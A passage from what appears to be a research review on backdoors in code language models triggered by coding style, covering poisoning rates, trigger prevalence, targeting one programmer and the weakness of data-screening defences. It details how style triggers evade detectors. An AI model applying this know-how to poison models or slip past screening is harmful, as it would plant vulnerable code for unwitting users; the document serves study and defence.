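Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, give a clearer warning about relying on training loss. They trained the same model on the same mixture of data four times, changing only the random seed. The final losses were within 0.007 of each other, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. This doesn't refute Ye and colleagues' score, because that score uses only the poisoned examples and *SilentCall* compared overall training loss, but it does show that models with nearly the same overall loss can have backdoors with very different success rates.

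The underscore's failure in clone detection is harder to explain. Copied code often has different names, so a clone detector may learn to rely less on names. But another naming convention worked 99.9% of the time in the same task, so this can't be the whole explanation. The number of poisoned examples doesn't explain the failure either. Clone detection probably had far more, which might have helped the increment, but the underscore did better in the task with fewer.

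The underscore's failure might also not be repeatable, since the name fragment failed in one clone detection experiment and succeeded in another with the same model and poisoning rate. It worked only 3.9% of the time in the experiment that tested the learnability score, but 99.65% of the time in the main comparison. Ye and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Other results in the paper vary too. One form of loop, tested as a trigger for CodeBERT in defect detection at a 1% poisoning rate, has success rates of 59%, 75%, 77% and 86% in different parts of the paper. Some of the test sets may have been small, since the three rates reported for another form of loop (31.65%, 84.81% and 89.87%) correspond exactly to 25, 67 and 71 successes out of 79. Ye and colleagues give single figures without showing how much they varied over repeated runs.

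*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* does report that variation for CodeBERT on three of the same tasks. At very low poisoning rates, the outcome could depend heavily on chance. When 0.1% of the clone detection data was poisoned, a renamed function triggered the backdoor 80% of the time on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 40 points. Four runs near 98% and one near 8% would produce those figures. Ye and colleagues used more poisoned data, which should make such failures rarer.

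The same study's results with triggers other than style support the view that the task matters. Rewriting a constant as an equivalent calculation was the weakest trigger in defect and clone detection, while dead code that varied between examples was the weakest in code repair. These comparisons used repeated runs, so they are better evidence than a single failure. They suggest that calling any feature a good trigger makes little sense without naming the task, the data and the model.

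The study also shows why attack success rates for defect detection need a baseline. When given triggered programs, an unpoisoned CodeBERT model already classified 51% to 63% of the flawed ones as sound. In clone detection, the unpoisoned model gave the attacker's answer about 8% of the time. Some of these errors may be due to what *Securing Code Understanding* calls natural backdoors, weaknesses that arise in models trained without poisoning. Others are ordinary errors by an inaccurate model.

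Ye and colleagues don't give a usable baseline for their style triggers. They list a 0% success rate for unpoisoned CodeT5 and StarCoder models, which is hard to reconcile with defect detection accuracies of only about 61%. If their CodeBERT model made as many errors as the one in the other study, poisoning would explain only a small part of the 70.5% success rate. Their baseline was probably lower than that error rate would imply, since their weakest patterns scored only 25%. The rates above 93% at higher poisoning levels are much harder to explain without a backdoor.

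### How many poisoned examples does a model need?

Ye and colleagues' results suggest that a small model can learn a style from a small number of examples, a question that studies of inserted text had left open. When the researchers poisoned 1% of the translation data, about 90 pairs, the selected triggers worked 78% of the time. However, they had applied each pattern consistently, and the unwanted output could be as simple as one added statement.

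Research on larger language models has mostly used words, dates or other text as triggers. The numbers of poisoned examples vary greatly.

| Study | Model size | Trigger | Unwanted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | fixed phrase | gibberish | 250 in pre-training | worked at every size |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | 4 billion | a year in the system date | an extra command that leaks credentials | 750 or more in fine-tuning | no reliable backdoor below 750 |
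| Tran and colleagues | 7 to 70 billion | formatter style | vulnerable code | 6,800 to 16,400 in fine-tuning | worked, but minimum unknown |

Pallakonda and colleagues tested most directly how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs. In 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, and success became common from about 1,000. As in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the share of poisoned data was a poor predictor of success, since even a dataset that was almost half poisoned could contain too few poisoned examples.

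But clean data can still dilute an attack when there are very few poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues used 20 poisoned samples. With a fixed piece of dead code as the trigger, the attack worked more than 60% of the time in datasets of up to 300,000 samples, but only 2% to 3% of the time in the full dataset of 454,451. No trigger worked more than 14% of the time in the full dataset.

The attack's success also depends on how developers train the model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with 0.1% of the data poisoned, the average success rate fell from over 80% when the model processed one example at a time to under 5% when it processed 32 together. The number of poisoned examples needed in one experiment therefore can't serve as a safety limit for another.

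Poisoning a model in pre-training is harder if the backdoor has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a malicious program, and an attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command to do so.

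In the largest model, a rare string used as the trigger worked only 1.4% of the time with 2,500 poisoned documents. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training data, the same type of trigger worked 10.5% of the time. But a file path containing a company's name worked 92.7% of the time. These results show that an ordinary-looking trigger can work better than a strange one. They don't isolate the effect of the trigger's wording, because the path was part of the user's request, while the rare string appeared in extra text attached to an unrelated task.

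Success with the file path also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they didn't test any.

None of these text triggers gives a direct estimate of how well style would work as a trigger, and Wang and colleagues' results include evidence for and against it. Triggers that varied from one example to the next were harder to learn than fixed ones, and a habit of syntax looks different in every program because the surrounding names and expressions change. But triggers with many more tokens worked better than short ones, and a habit may recur throughout a file. Rarer tokens also tended to work better, though the correlations between rarity and success were only small to moderate, from −0.11 to −0.40 depending on the model.

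The results for naming and syntax come from models with at most 3 billion parameters. Two of the five tasks only require choosing between two answers, and the other three produce short summaries or single functions. Current code models are far larger and can edit several files in one session. *AKRASIA* (2026) attacks newer models that reason before they answer, but its triggers are comments, dead code and replaced names chosen to suit each program. The closest evidence on larger code models comes from Tran and colleagues, who tested formatter styles rather than habits of naming or syntax.

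## How often would ordinary code match a style trigger by accident?

Anyone who happens to write in the trigger style can set off the backdoor. A common style will set it off during routine testing, where somebody may notice, but a rare one may be missing from the test set, in which case the poisoned model will look normal.

Suppose a share *p* of ordinary files contain the trigger pattern. If a tester picks *n* unrelated files, the chance that none of them contains it is

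(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a pattern appears in 0.3% of files, a test set of 100 files has a 74% chance of missing it, and a set of 1,000 files still has a 5% chance. If it appears in 20% of files, a set of 100 is practically certain to include it. The tester also has to check the code for security flaws, since a benchmark that scores only whether code works won't reveal them.

### Prevalence in C code

Ye and colleagues parsed the C files in The Stack, a very large collection of public code, and measured what share contained each of their patterns. The share ranged from 0.30%, for a `for` loop with no stopping condition in its header, to 88.43%, for defining a variable in one statement and giving it a value in another. They treat any pattern below 10% as rare enough for a trigger.

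The table compares prevalence with the success rates for CodeBERT in defect detection, which also uses C code, at a 1% poisoning rate.

| Pattern | Share of C files | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| `i += 1` for increments | 0.44% | 25% |
| Arrays allocated while the program runs | 0.46% | 85% |
| Names that start with an underscore | 1.48% | 97% |
| `for` loops with an empty header | 1.71% | 77% |
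| `i = i + 1` for increments | 1.73% | 29% |
| `++i` for increments | 8.81% | 29% |
| `while` loops | 14.88% | 43% |
| Defining each variable where it is first used | 43.68% | 30% |

The three strongest triggers in the table each occur in fewer than 2% of files, but so do two of the weakest. Rarity may help a trigger, but it doesn't ensure that a model will learn it, so Ye and colleagues also measure learnability.

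A pattern found in 1.71% of files would occur in about 171 of 10,000 ordinary prompts. If the backdoor worked on 77% of those, it would misfire about 132 times. This assumes that prompts resemble whole files from The Stack, but a prompt with only one short function has fewer places for the pattern to appear. The matches would also be unevenly spread, because files from one project tend to share habits. Most of the 171 prompts might come from a few teams, who would see the backdoor misfire repeatedly.

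The prevalence figures are approximate. Ye and colleagues list standard `for` loops in 27.92% of files but `for` loops of any kind in only 21.24%, which is impossible if the program counted every file that contains each pattern. It may have counted some patterns only in files that use them throughout.

### How a common pattern weakens the backdoor

A common pattern also makes the backdoor harder to plant, because the model sees many clean examples in which the pattern comes with a normal output. If *r* is the poisoning rate and *q* is the pattern's prevalence in the clean examples, the poisoned share of all examples with the pattern is

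r / (r + (1 − r)q).

If 1% of training examples are poisoned and 1.71% of clean examples happen to contain the trigger pattern, about 37% of the examples with the pattern are poisoned. If 60% of clean examples contain it, that share is less than 2%, so the pattern is very little help in predicting which output to give.

Ye and colleagues tested two naming habits as triggers, separating words with underscores and starting names with an underscore. The attack worked less often as these habits became more common in the clean defect-detection data, and its average success rate fell below 50% at 60% prevalence. That rate may still overstate the backdoor's effect, since an unpoisoned model also mistakes many flawed functions for sound ones. The experiment covered only CodeBERT and one task, so 60% is not a general threshold.

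One result seems to contradict it. Giving variables their values in a separate statement worked as a trigger 100% of the time in clone detection, with only 1% of the data poisoned, even though 88.43% of C files have this habit.

The clone-detection data are in Java, where the habit may be much less common. Ye and colleagues say they chose their main triggers from patterns with a prevalence below 10% in the relevant language, and they list this habit as a trigger for clone detection. But the list gives the language as C++, although they describe the dataset as Java, and they don't report the habit's prevalence in either language.

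The way they counted may also matter. A file counts towards the 88.43% if it separates the two steps even once, whereas the attacker's tool separates them for every variable it can. About 50% of the C files contain at least one variable that gets its value where it is defined. If those counts are right, at most about half of the files always separate the two steps, and a model could learn to react only to code that always does. Ye and colleagues could test both explanations by measuring how often and how consistently code in the clean clone-detection data separates the steps.

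### How common are formatter styles?

Formatter styles are meant to be common. Tran and colleagues read the contribution guidelines of leading Python repositories and found that 68% enforce a style by requiring a formatter or a linter, a tool that checks code for style problems and likely mistakes. The figure doesn't show how many projects use Black, Yapf or any other particular style. They also report that Visual Studio Code plug-ins for formatters such as Black and Yapf have more than 4.7 million users.

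Style rules seem to be less common outside the leading Python projects, though other studies have measured different things. In *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?*, Hora, Montandon and Costa (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 active repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They found that 20.1% had an `.editorconfig` file, which gives editors shared settings for things like indentation. A project can use either this file or a formatter without the other.

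*Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices* (Kupari, Giacaman and Terragni, 2026) examined 1,036 popular Java projects, searching their main documentation and looking for the settings files of two common style checkers. It found no mention of a coding standard in 880 projects (85%), a general mention of code style in 140, and a reference to Google's Java guide in 16. But a project's stated policy is a poor predictor of how its code is written. Of the projects that named Google's guide, 75% broke its rules on programming practices, such as handling errors properly, rarely enough to count as compliant, compared with 66% of those that mentioned no standard. The study didn't check indentation, spacing or brace placement, so it can't show how many projects have the layout of a particular formatter.

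None of these studies reports the prevalence of Yapf's style, the main trigger in Tran and colleagues' experiments, so the table shows the effect of different values. It applies the team's input-validation rates for selected real-world scripts (90.9% for Yapf prompts, 5.8% for unformatted ones and 3.4% for the untouched model) to 10,000 similar prompts. It assumes that the poisoned model treats every style except Yapf as unformatted.

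| Share of prompts in Yapf style | Vulnerable completions, Yapf prompts | Vulnerable completions, other prompts | Total | Total for the untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 574 | 665 | 340 |
| 5% | 455 | 551 | 1,006 | 340 |
| 50% | 4,545 | 290 | 4,835 | 340 |

If half of the prompts were in Yapf style, almost half of all completions would be vulnerable, and an ordinary security scan would expose the model. If only 1% were, there would be about twice the normal number of vulnerable completions, which a tester could easily attribute to a mediocre model. Most of the vulnerable code would then go to people who don't use Yapf.

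### Targeting one programmer

The numbers are much worse for an attacker who wants to reach a single person through that person's own style. Suppose that 10,000 people use the poisoned model and each sends one prompt. The backdoor fires on 90% of the target's prompts and 1% of everyone else's. The expected numbers of activations are

target: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

others: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100.

About 111 other people would set off the backdoor for every time the target did. Authorship attribution has the same problem when the true author may not be among the candidates, because even a small error rate produces many false matches in a large population.

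The attacker may not care about harming bystanders, but any of them could discover the flaw. If each of the 100 had a 5% chance of noticing and reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99%.

The result depends mainly on the number of users and the false-alarm rate.

| Users | False-alarm rate | Other people who set it off | Target's share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
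| 10,000 | 18% | 1,800 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 47% |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 83% |

The 18% is the false-match rate from Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' verification test. A poisoned code model's rate might be higher or lower. Even at 1%, the attacker would need another way to limit who uses the model, such as persuading only the target's team to install it.

Requiring a combination of rare habits could lower the false-alarm rate. If starting names with an underscore and leaving `for` headers empty were independent, about 2.5 in 10,000 C files would contain both. But programmers often learn several habits from the same textbook, employer or project, so the real figure could be much higher. Ye and colleagues tested pairs of habits as triggers but don't report how often those pairs occur in ordinary code.

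The calculation also assumes one prompt per person. If each person sends 100 prompts, a 1% false-alarm rate could mean that the same 100 people set off the backdoor every time, or that each prompt has an independent 1% chance of setting it off, in which case about 6,300 people would do so at least once. Style is fairly stable, so the first case is probably closer to the truth. The people affected would then see repeated flaws, which might help them connect the problem to the model.

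### Is AI making code more uniform?

These rates will change as language models write more code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) covers 128,018 GitHub projects and estimates that 22% to 29% of them use coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks with little supervision. Only 12% had files or settings that mentioned an agent, and the rest of the estimate comes from a sample of commits, the saved changes to a project. The estimate doesn't measure how much of the code agents wrote.

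Names in code are becoming more alike across GitHub repositories. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, measured the names in each repository in 27 ways, such as their average length and how many use snake_case (words separated by underscores). They averaged the differences between all pairs of repositories created in the same quarter. For Python, the average difference fell by 19.7% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Naming also became less diverse recently in JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Go and Rust, though at different times and by different amounts.

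Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, found a similar trend in over 20,000 repositories linked to scientific papers. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Single-letter variable names and names ending in digits became less common, and most of the language models they tested also avoid such names. The trends were weaker in C and C++.

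Neither study proves that AI caused the change. Xu and colleagues note that some of the trends began before language models were in wide use. Tamura and Tsugawa compared new repositories whose commit messages mentioned an AI tool with ones whose messages didn't. In Python, 80.2% of function names in the first group were in snake_case, against 73.2% in the second. In Java, where camelCase is the norm, the camelCase share was 85.6% against 77.8%. The repositories that mentioned AI followed each language's usual convention more closely, but their owners may also differ in other ways.

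AI models write code in different enough styles that Bisztray and colleagues could usually tell which model had written a program. But if many developers use the same model, its habits, though distinctive, could become too common to make a good trigger for targeting one person.

As code grows more uniform, unusual habits become rarer, so fewer strangers match a personal trigger by accident. But the target probably uses AI too, and AI-written code may lack the target's habits. Suppose AI wrote half of the files people send to the model, and none of those files contained the trigger. In the earlier example, the hit rate would fall from 90% to 45% and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.5%. There would still be about 111 accidental activations for each intended one, but the attacker would reach the target only half as often.

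These studies of uniformity mostly cover names, and neither measured how often programmers use the loops and increments that Ye and colleagues tested. The Stack dates from 2022, so its prevalence figures may be out of date for new code.

In five of the six languages, Tamura and Tsugawa found that repositories were more alike when their owners had contributed to the same project, even among the newest and most uniform repositories. A target's colleagues are therefore more likely than strangers to set off a trigger based on naming, so the false-alarm rate within a small team could be well above the 1% assumed in the table.

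## Do findings about authorship features carry over to triggers?

Some findings carry over. Authorship research is a good guide to which coding habits will remain in a prompt after a formatter or a set of rules has processed it, but it is much less reliable for predicting which of those habits a code model will learn as a trigger, because attribution and backdoors use style differently.

### What each use of style requires

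An authorship classifier can combine many weak clues. Suppose each of ten independent clues is twice as likely to appear in Anna's code as in Ben's. If a program contains all ten, together they favour Anna by 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰), although each clue alone favours her by only 2 to 1.

The classifier can usually search a whole file for these clues. The files in Li and colleagues' four datasets averaged 74 to 139 lines. When they collected C code from GitHub, they left out files of fewer than 30 lines. Even a whole file doesn't show every habit. In their worked example, only nine of the 23 style attributes applied to the program.

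A poisoned code model has to react to a single prompt, which may be shorter than the samples in authorship studies. The scripts that Tran and colleagues generated averaged 23 to 30 lines, depending on the vulnerability, before the researchers removed a function for the model to write. Yapf's style still set off the backdoor in most of them. But the model only had to tell formatted code from unformatted code, and a formatter can change many lines of even a short script. Telling one programmer from hundreds of others in so little code would be much harder.

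A code model might also add up clues across a prompt, but it doesn't always. Ye and colleagues trained CodeBERT on triggers that combined two habits, then tested it on code with only one. With 1% of the defect-detection data poisoned, a trigger combining leading underscores with a longer form of increment worked 92% of the time. The underscores alone worked 89% of the time and the increment alone only 6%, so the model had learned the underscores and largely ignored the increment.

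With 10% of the data poisoned, the increment alone triggered the backdoor 50% of the time if it had been paired with underscores in training, and 80% of the time if it had been paired with camelCase, which the model learned less readily. A model seems to learn less about a habit when an easier clue appears alongside it. If an authorship classifier learned this way, removing one habit could defeat it.

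The two uses also favour different habits. On average, attribution gains most from habits that divide programmers evenly, whereas a trigger generally works better if it is rare in clean code. If a share *p* of authors always show a habit and the rest never do, its information gain is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Suppose the share of authors with a habit equals the share of C files in which Ye and colleagues found it. Defining each variable where it is first used (43.68%) then gives an average of 0.99 bits of information, close to the maximum of one bit. Starting names with an underscore (1.48%) gives only 0.11 bits, but when the underscore appears, it would reduce a list of 250 candidates to about four. A rare habit can therefore help with both attribution and poisoning, even if its average information gain is low.

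### The case for carrying the findings over

A formatter changes code in the same way whether the code then goes to an authorship classifier or a backdoored model. Black does not change names, loops or increments, so both can still use these habits. Ye and colleagues relied on this when they designed their triggers.

Their patterns also resemble the attributes that Li and colleagues had catalogued for authorship attribution in *RoPGen*. Seven of the nine types have a close counterpart.

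| Trigger patterns (Ye and colleagues) | Authorship attributes (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| Naming convention | same four conventions |
| Where local variables are defined | same |
| Where local variables get their first value | same |
| Defining several variables together or separately | same |
| Form of increment | same |
| `for`, `while` or `do-while` loops | `for` or `while` loops |
| Fixed or dynamic memory for arrays | same |
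| `num = num + 1` or `num += 1` in assignments | no close counterpart |
| Arrangement of a `for` loop's header | no close counterpart |

Some of the wording is nearly identical too. Both lists have an entry called "location of defining local variables", for example.

The papers share two authors, Zhen Li and Shouhuai Xu. Li is the first author of the authorship paper and the corresponding author of the backdoor paper. Ye and colleagues cite the authorship paper only as an example of rewriting code to improve models, and they don't say their list came from it. They credit CodeMark, a 2023 method for watermarking code datasets, with showing that style patterns can work as triggers.

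The overlap is therefore weak evidence that authorship features make good triggers. The shared authors may have reused a list they knew. Both teams also needed coding habits that software can rewrite without changing what a program does, which would have led them towards similar lists anyway.

The overlap also covers less than a third of the authorship catalogue. The other 16 attributes include macros, included files, most library calls, and the length or nesting of functions. One of the 16, temporary variable names, partly matches a trigger pattern that uses unusual loop variable names.

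Horlboge and colleagues found that text in strings, included files, library calls and overall organisation still identified authors after normalisation. Ye and colleagues' patterns involve almost none of these features, although dynamic arrays require a library call in C. The features that are hardest to remove from code are therefore among those with the least evidence that they work as style triggers.

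### The case against

Layout is the clearest case where findings about authorship don't carry over to triggers. Layout features made up about 1% of the features that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues selected in 2015, and a formatter erases most of a programmer's personal layout. Ye and colleagues therefore ruled out triggers based on whitespace or line breaks as ineffective. But a formatter's layout triggered vulnerable code in all four models that Tran and colleagues poisoned.

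These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of layout. If Alice and Bob both run Yapf with the same settings, their layouts become nearly identical, so an authorship classifier has one less way to tell them apart. But their shared layout now distinguishes them from people who don't use Yapf, and Yapf reapplies it every time they format a file.

Authorship studies of individuals were unlikely to reveal this, because they test whether a feature separates one person from another. Research on groups was a better guide. For example, when Nirob and colleagues separated human-written code from machine-written code, some of their most useful features came from white space.

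Where programmers define their variables is another counterexample. Li and colleagues inferred that Java contest programmers differ strongly in this habit, but one version of it, defining each variable at first use, was a poor trigger in both tasks where Ye and colleagues tested it. The habit may help identify authors because many people have it and many don't, but that also makes it a weak signal for a backdoor.

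A trigger's success can also change completely from one task to another, as it did for the leading underscore. The accuracy of attribution methods varies with the data too, but less. On Java contest code, Li and colleagues' word-based network was 98.5% accurate and their code2vec classifier 86.2%. On Java code from GitHub, code2vec did better, with 95.4% against the word-based network's 88.4%.

A likely reason is that researchers train an authorship classifier to recognise authors, so any stable habit can help it, whereas they train a code model mainly for other tasks, such as finding flaws or matching copied code. The trigger then has to compete with the features that help with those tasks, and attribution experiments don't measure this competition. Training may even teach the model to ignore the kind of feature the attacker chose.

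### Which normalisation result applies to a backdoor?

Horlboge and colleagues' normalisation rules hid most authors from classifiers trained only on ordinary code, but were much less effective against classifiers also trained on normalised code. The studies of style triggers don't make this comparison, so we can only infer which result applies to a backdoor.

The unadapted result is the closer analogue for a downloaded model that already has a backdoor, because the developer normalises only the prompts and doesn't change the model's weights. If the rules rewrite the trigger, the model can't learn to use other clues, whereas a retrained classifier can. This assumes the attacker didn't train the model on code normalised in the same way. Attribution accuracy also doesn't predict a backdoor's success rate, because identifying which of 30 authors wrote some code is a different problem from detecting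 a trigger.

If an attacker poisons public data and the developer normalises it before training, the adapted result seems the closer comparison, because the model learns from normalised examples. But that result probably overstates how much of a trigger made of one or two habits would survive. An author's files share many habits, so a retrained classifier can use whichever ones remain. Poisoned examples made from many people's programs may share only the pattern that the attacker added. Once normalisation removes that pattern, little or nothing connects those examples with the attacker's output.

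A test by Ye and colleagues supports this. Their trigger was a `for` loop with an empty header. Without any defence, it worked 86% to 94% of the time in defect detection, depending on the poisoning rate. When they rewrote the loops in the training data into another form of `for` loop, its success rate fell to between 5% and 9%.

Replacing `for` loops with `while` loops, however, had almost no effect. This is odd, because a loop with an empty header is still a `for` loop and should have been replaced. The rewriting tool may have skipped that unusual form. If so, a defender can't assume that a rule for a common construct also covers its rare variants.

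The adapted result would apply better to a trigger based on one person's whole style. The poisoned examples would share many habits, as an author's files do, and normalisation might leave enough of them for the model to learn the trigger.

### When training data and prompts use the same formatter

If a developer runs Black on all the training data and every prompt, a trigger made of names or syntax survives, so formatting gives no protection against it. If the trigger is Yapf's layout, Black replaces most of it. The poisoned examples then look much like clean ones, and the model has little or nothing to associate with the attacker's output.

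If the trigger is Black's own layout, every clean example contains it too. With 1% of the data poisoned, only 1% of the examples in Black style have the attacker's output, the same share as in the whole dataset. The layout therefore doesn't help the model predict which output to give, so in theory it can't become a trigger.

One of Ye and colleagues' results seems to contradict this. When, as a defence, they rewrote the loops in all the training data in the trigger's form, the attack's success rate rose to between 97% and almost 100%. They attribute the rise to the defence spreading the trigger. But the defence spread it mostly to clean examples, which should have weakened the backdoor, as happened in their own test of prevalence.

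The accuracy figures suggest that this experiment differed from the case of a shared formatter, because the researchers probably didn't rewrite the loops in the test programs. At a 1% poisoning rate, accuracy on clean test programs was 62.5% with the defence and 62.9% without it. If the researchers had rewritten the loops in those programs too, the model should have classified almost every flawed function with a `for` loop as sound, and accuracy should have fallen noticeably. Leaving the test programs unchanged still doesn't explain how the model learned the trigger so well, so the experiment needs repeating with the same rewriting applied to both training and test data.

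Someone who downloads a poisoned model controls only the prompts. If they run every prompt through the formatter that produces the trigger, they will supply the trigger each time. Switching to another formatter might stop the backdoor, but Tran and colleagues don't report testing this.

### One programmer's style as a trigger

No published experiment appears to have used one programmer's whole coding style as a trigger. Tran and colleagues suggested the idea but tested only formatter styles.

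In the nearest case in code, the trigger is a project. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, an article from the security company AISLE, describes models trained to fix vulnerabilities in code. In ordinary projects the models made only the fix, but in the Linux kernel they also inserted a harmless line that prints a message. The training included other C projects as contrasts, so the C language alone couldn't be the trigger. According to AISLE, the models identified the kernel by its file paths and coding style. The paths alone might have been enough, so this isn't clear evidence of a style trigger. The kernel's style also comes from many people following shared rules rather than from one author.

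Noppel and Wressnegger define attacks on code assistants by patterns that occur in the prompts of a specific group of users. A formatter's style fits this definition well because the formatter's users are such a group. The definition could in principle cover a single person, but only if that person reliably produced a pattern that others rarely do.

Research on English text comes closer to using an individual's style as a trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which tests a way to remove backdoors from language models, includes Shakespeare's style among its triggers. But a paraphrasing model based on GPT-2 produced the text in that style, so the trigger could have included the paraphraser's quirks. If a programmer's style were the trigger, the programmer would write the prompts naturally, and the style would vary.

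High attribution accuracy can't replace a direct test, partly because a person's style consists of tendencies that don't all appear in every file. Li and colleagues' imitation tool allows for this when it summarises a programmer's style. It averages numerical attributes, such as nesting depth, over several files. For other attributes, it lists every option the person uses, starting with the most common. Someone who usually writes `my_count` but sometimes writes `myCount` would have both conventions in their profile.

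Ye and colleagues' tool, by contrast, applies the trigger to every construct it can in a poisoned example. Real code would match a personal trigger less consistently. If a trigger needs five habits, and each appears independently in 80% of the target's prompts, all five would appear together in only about 33% of the prompts (0.8⁵). An authorship classifier could still identify the right person when one or two habits were missing, because the remaining evidence could be enough to rank that person above the other candidates.

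A backdoor would also need training examples in the target programmer's style. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues' classifier learned each style from eight files, but the style-trigger experiments used from about 90 to more than 16,000 poisoned examples. If the programmer hasn't published enough suitable code, the attacker would have to imitate their style.

Automatic imitation of a person's coding style is unreliable. Li and colleagues gave their tool two files by the person it was meant to imitate, and on C++ contest code the word-based classifier attributed the result to that person less than half the time. A code model trained on such imitations might learn patterns the tool produces and fail to react to code the person actually wrote.

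Attribution studies also mostly test an easier task, picking a file's author from a fixed list. A personal trigger is closer to authorship verification, except that the model would have to distinguish the target's code from anything its other users might write.

A programmer's style may also change over time, and Horváth and colleagues call the study of such changes stylochronometry. An investigator can retrain a classifier on a person's recent code, but a model that someone has already downloaded keeps the trigger it learned. The change may be slow, since Caliskan-Islam and colleagues could still identify most contestants after two years. However, that was before language models wrote much of people's code.

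A personal trigger is still possible despite these difficulties. Krčo and colleagues showed that a speech model can react to one person's natural voice, and a code model might likewise learn to react to a combination of coding habits that no researcher has listed.

### What a defender has to cover

The table combines the evidence from both kinds of research. "None" means that the studies discussed here didn't test the feature as a style trigger, so it isn't evidence that the feature is safe.

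| Feature | Does it survive? | Evidence as a trigger | What a defender has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal layout | A formatter removes most of it | None | Prompts that nobody has formatted |
| A formatter's layout | Returns whenever the formatter runs, though another formatter replaces most of it | Worked in four language models completing Python code | Each common formatter's style, tested separately |
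| Names | Survive formatting but not systematic renaming | Worked in some tasks and failed in others, in small models | Names in both training data and prompts, for each task |
| Loops, increments and variable definitions | Survive formatting and renaming, though rules change the forms they recognise | Worked in some tasks and failed in others, in small models | All equivalent forms, including rare ones |
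| Included files and library calls | Mostly survive normalisation | Almost none, apart from dynamic arrays | Features that a tool can't safely rewrite |
| Overall organisation | Survives nearly everything except heavy obfuscation | None | Differences that span a whole file or project |
| One programmer's combination of habits | Often survives well enough to identify the author | None | Real prompts from the people who use the model |

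## How can a backdoor tied to style be detected or removed?

A team that trains its own model can screen the training data or rewrite it in a standard form. A team that downloads a finished model can scan it, retrain it, change the prompts it receives and check the code it writes. Most of these defences work less well against style triggers than against inserted text, and some that look promising have no published tests.

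### Checking where data and models come from

Before training on public code, a team can check who wrote it. Ye and colleagues propose audits that look for unusual authors and submissions, but they didn't test them. An auditor might find, for example, that most of the training examples with a rare form of loop came from a few new accounts. A repository's stars and forks are weak evidence that it is safe, because an attacker can inflate both.

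Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two ways an attacker can tamper with a downloadable model. The first is to put malicious code in the model's files, which can run as soon as somebody loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners look for such code. The second is to put a backdoor in the model's weights, where a malware scanner won't find it. A digital signature can confirm that nobody has changed the files since the publisher signed them, but this doesn't help against the attack that Tran and colleagues describe, because the publisher is the attacker.

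### Screening the training data

Many defences for code models look for outliers in the training data, remove them and retrain the model, according to Chen and colleagues. One widely used method, spectral signatures, starts with a model trained on the suspect data. The model converts each example *x*ⱼ into a list of numbers, R(*x*ⱼ), that represents it internally. The defender subtracts the average list, R̄, from each of these lists and finds the direction *v* in which the results vary most. Each example's outlier score is

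τⱼ = ((R(xⱼ) − R̄) · v)².

Suppose each list has two numbers, the average is (2, 1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). An example at (3, 1) differs from the average by (1, 0), so its score is (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8)² = 0.36. An example at (5, 5) differs by (3, 4), so its score is (3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8)² = 25. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times the number they expect to be poisoned.

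Activation clustering also uses the model's internal numbers. It compresses the activations, or outputs, of the model's last hidden layer for each example, then groups examples with similar activations. If the trigger strongly affects the model, the poisoned examples should form their own group.

Ye and colleagues tested both methods and two newer ones, BadActs and DAN, on style triggers. BadActs checks for activations outside their normal range, and DAN measures how far an example's internal representation is from those of clean examples. They poisoned 10% of the training data.

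| Method | CodeT5: poisoned examples found | CodeT5: clean examples flagged | StarCoder: poisoned examples found | StarCoder: clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 16.1% | 23.2% | 48.4% | 26.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 19.5% | 4.1% | 30.3% | 3.3% |
| BadActs | 16.9% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| DAN | 21.1% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Average | 18.4% | 8.7% | 21.1% | 9.8% |

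The average detection rate for inserted triggers was between 52% and 66%, depending on the trigger and the model. In three of the eight tests on style triggers, the method flagged a larger share of the clean examples than of the poisoned ones, so removing examples at random would have worked better.

Removing the flagged examples would hardly change the poisoning rate. If 100 of 1,000 training examples were poisoned, a defender would remove about 18 poisoned examples and 79 clean ones at the average rates for CodeT5. The poisoning rate would fall from 10% to 9%, with 82 poisoned examples among the remaining 903. In the tests on CodeBERT, a 5% poisoning rate was enough for style triggers to work more than 93% of the time.

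### Tuning spectral signatures

Spectral signatures can work much better with settings other than the usual ones, at least against inserted triggers. Le and colleagues varied how many directions the method uses, which model supplies the internal representations and how many examples the defender removes. They tried 28 combinations against nine attacks on a code-summarising model, retraining it each time to see whether the backdoor still worked. The usual settings already reduced the success rate to zero for four attacks. The table shows the other five.

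| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Success with usual settings | Success with best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
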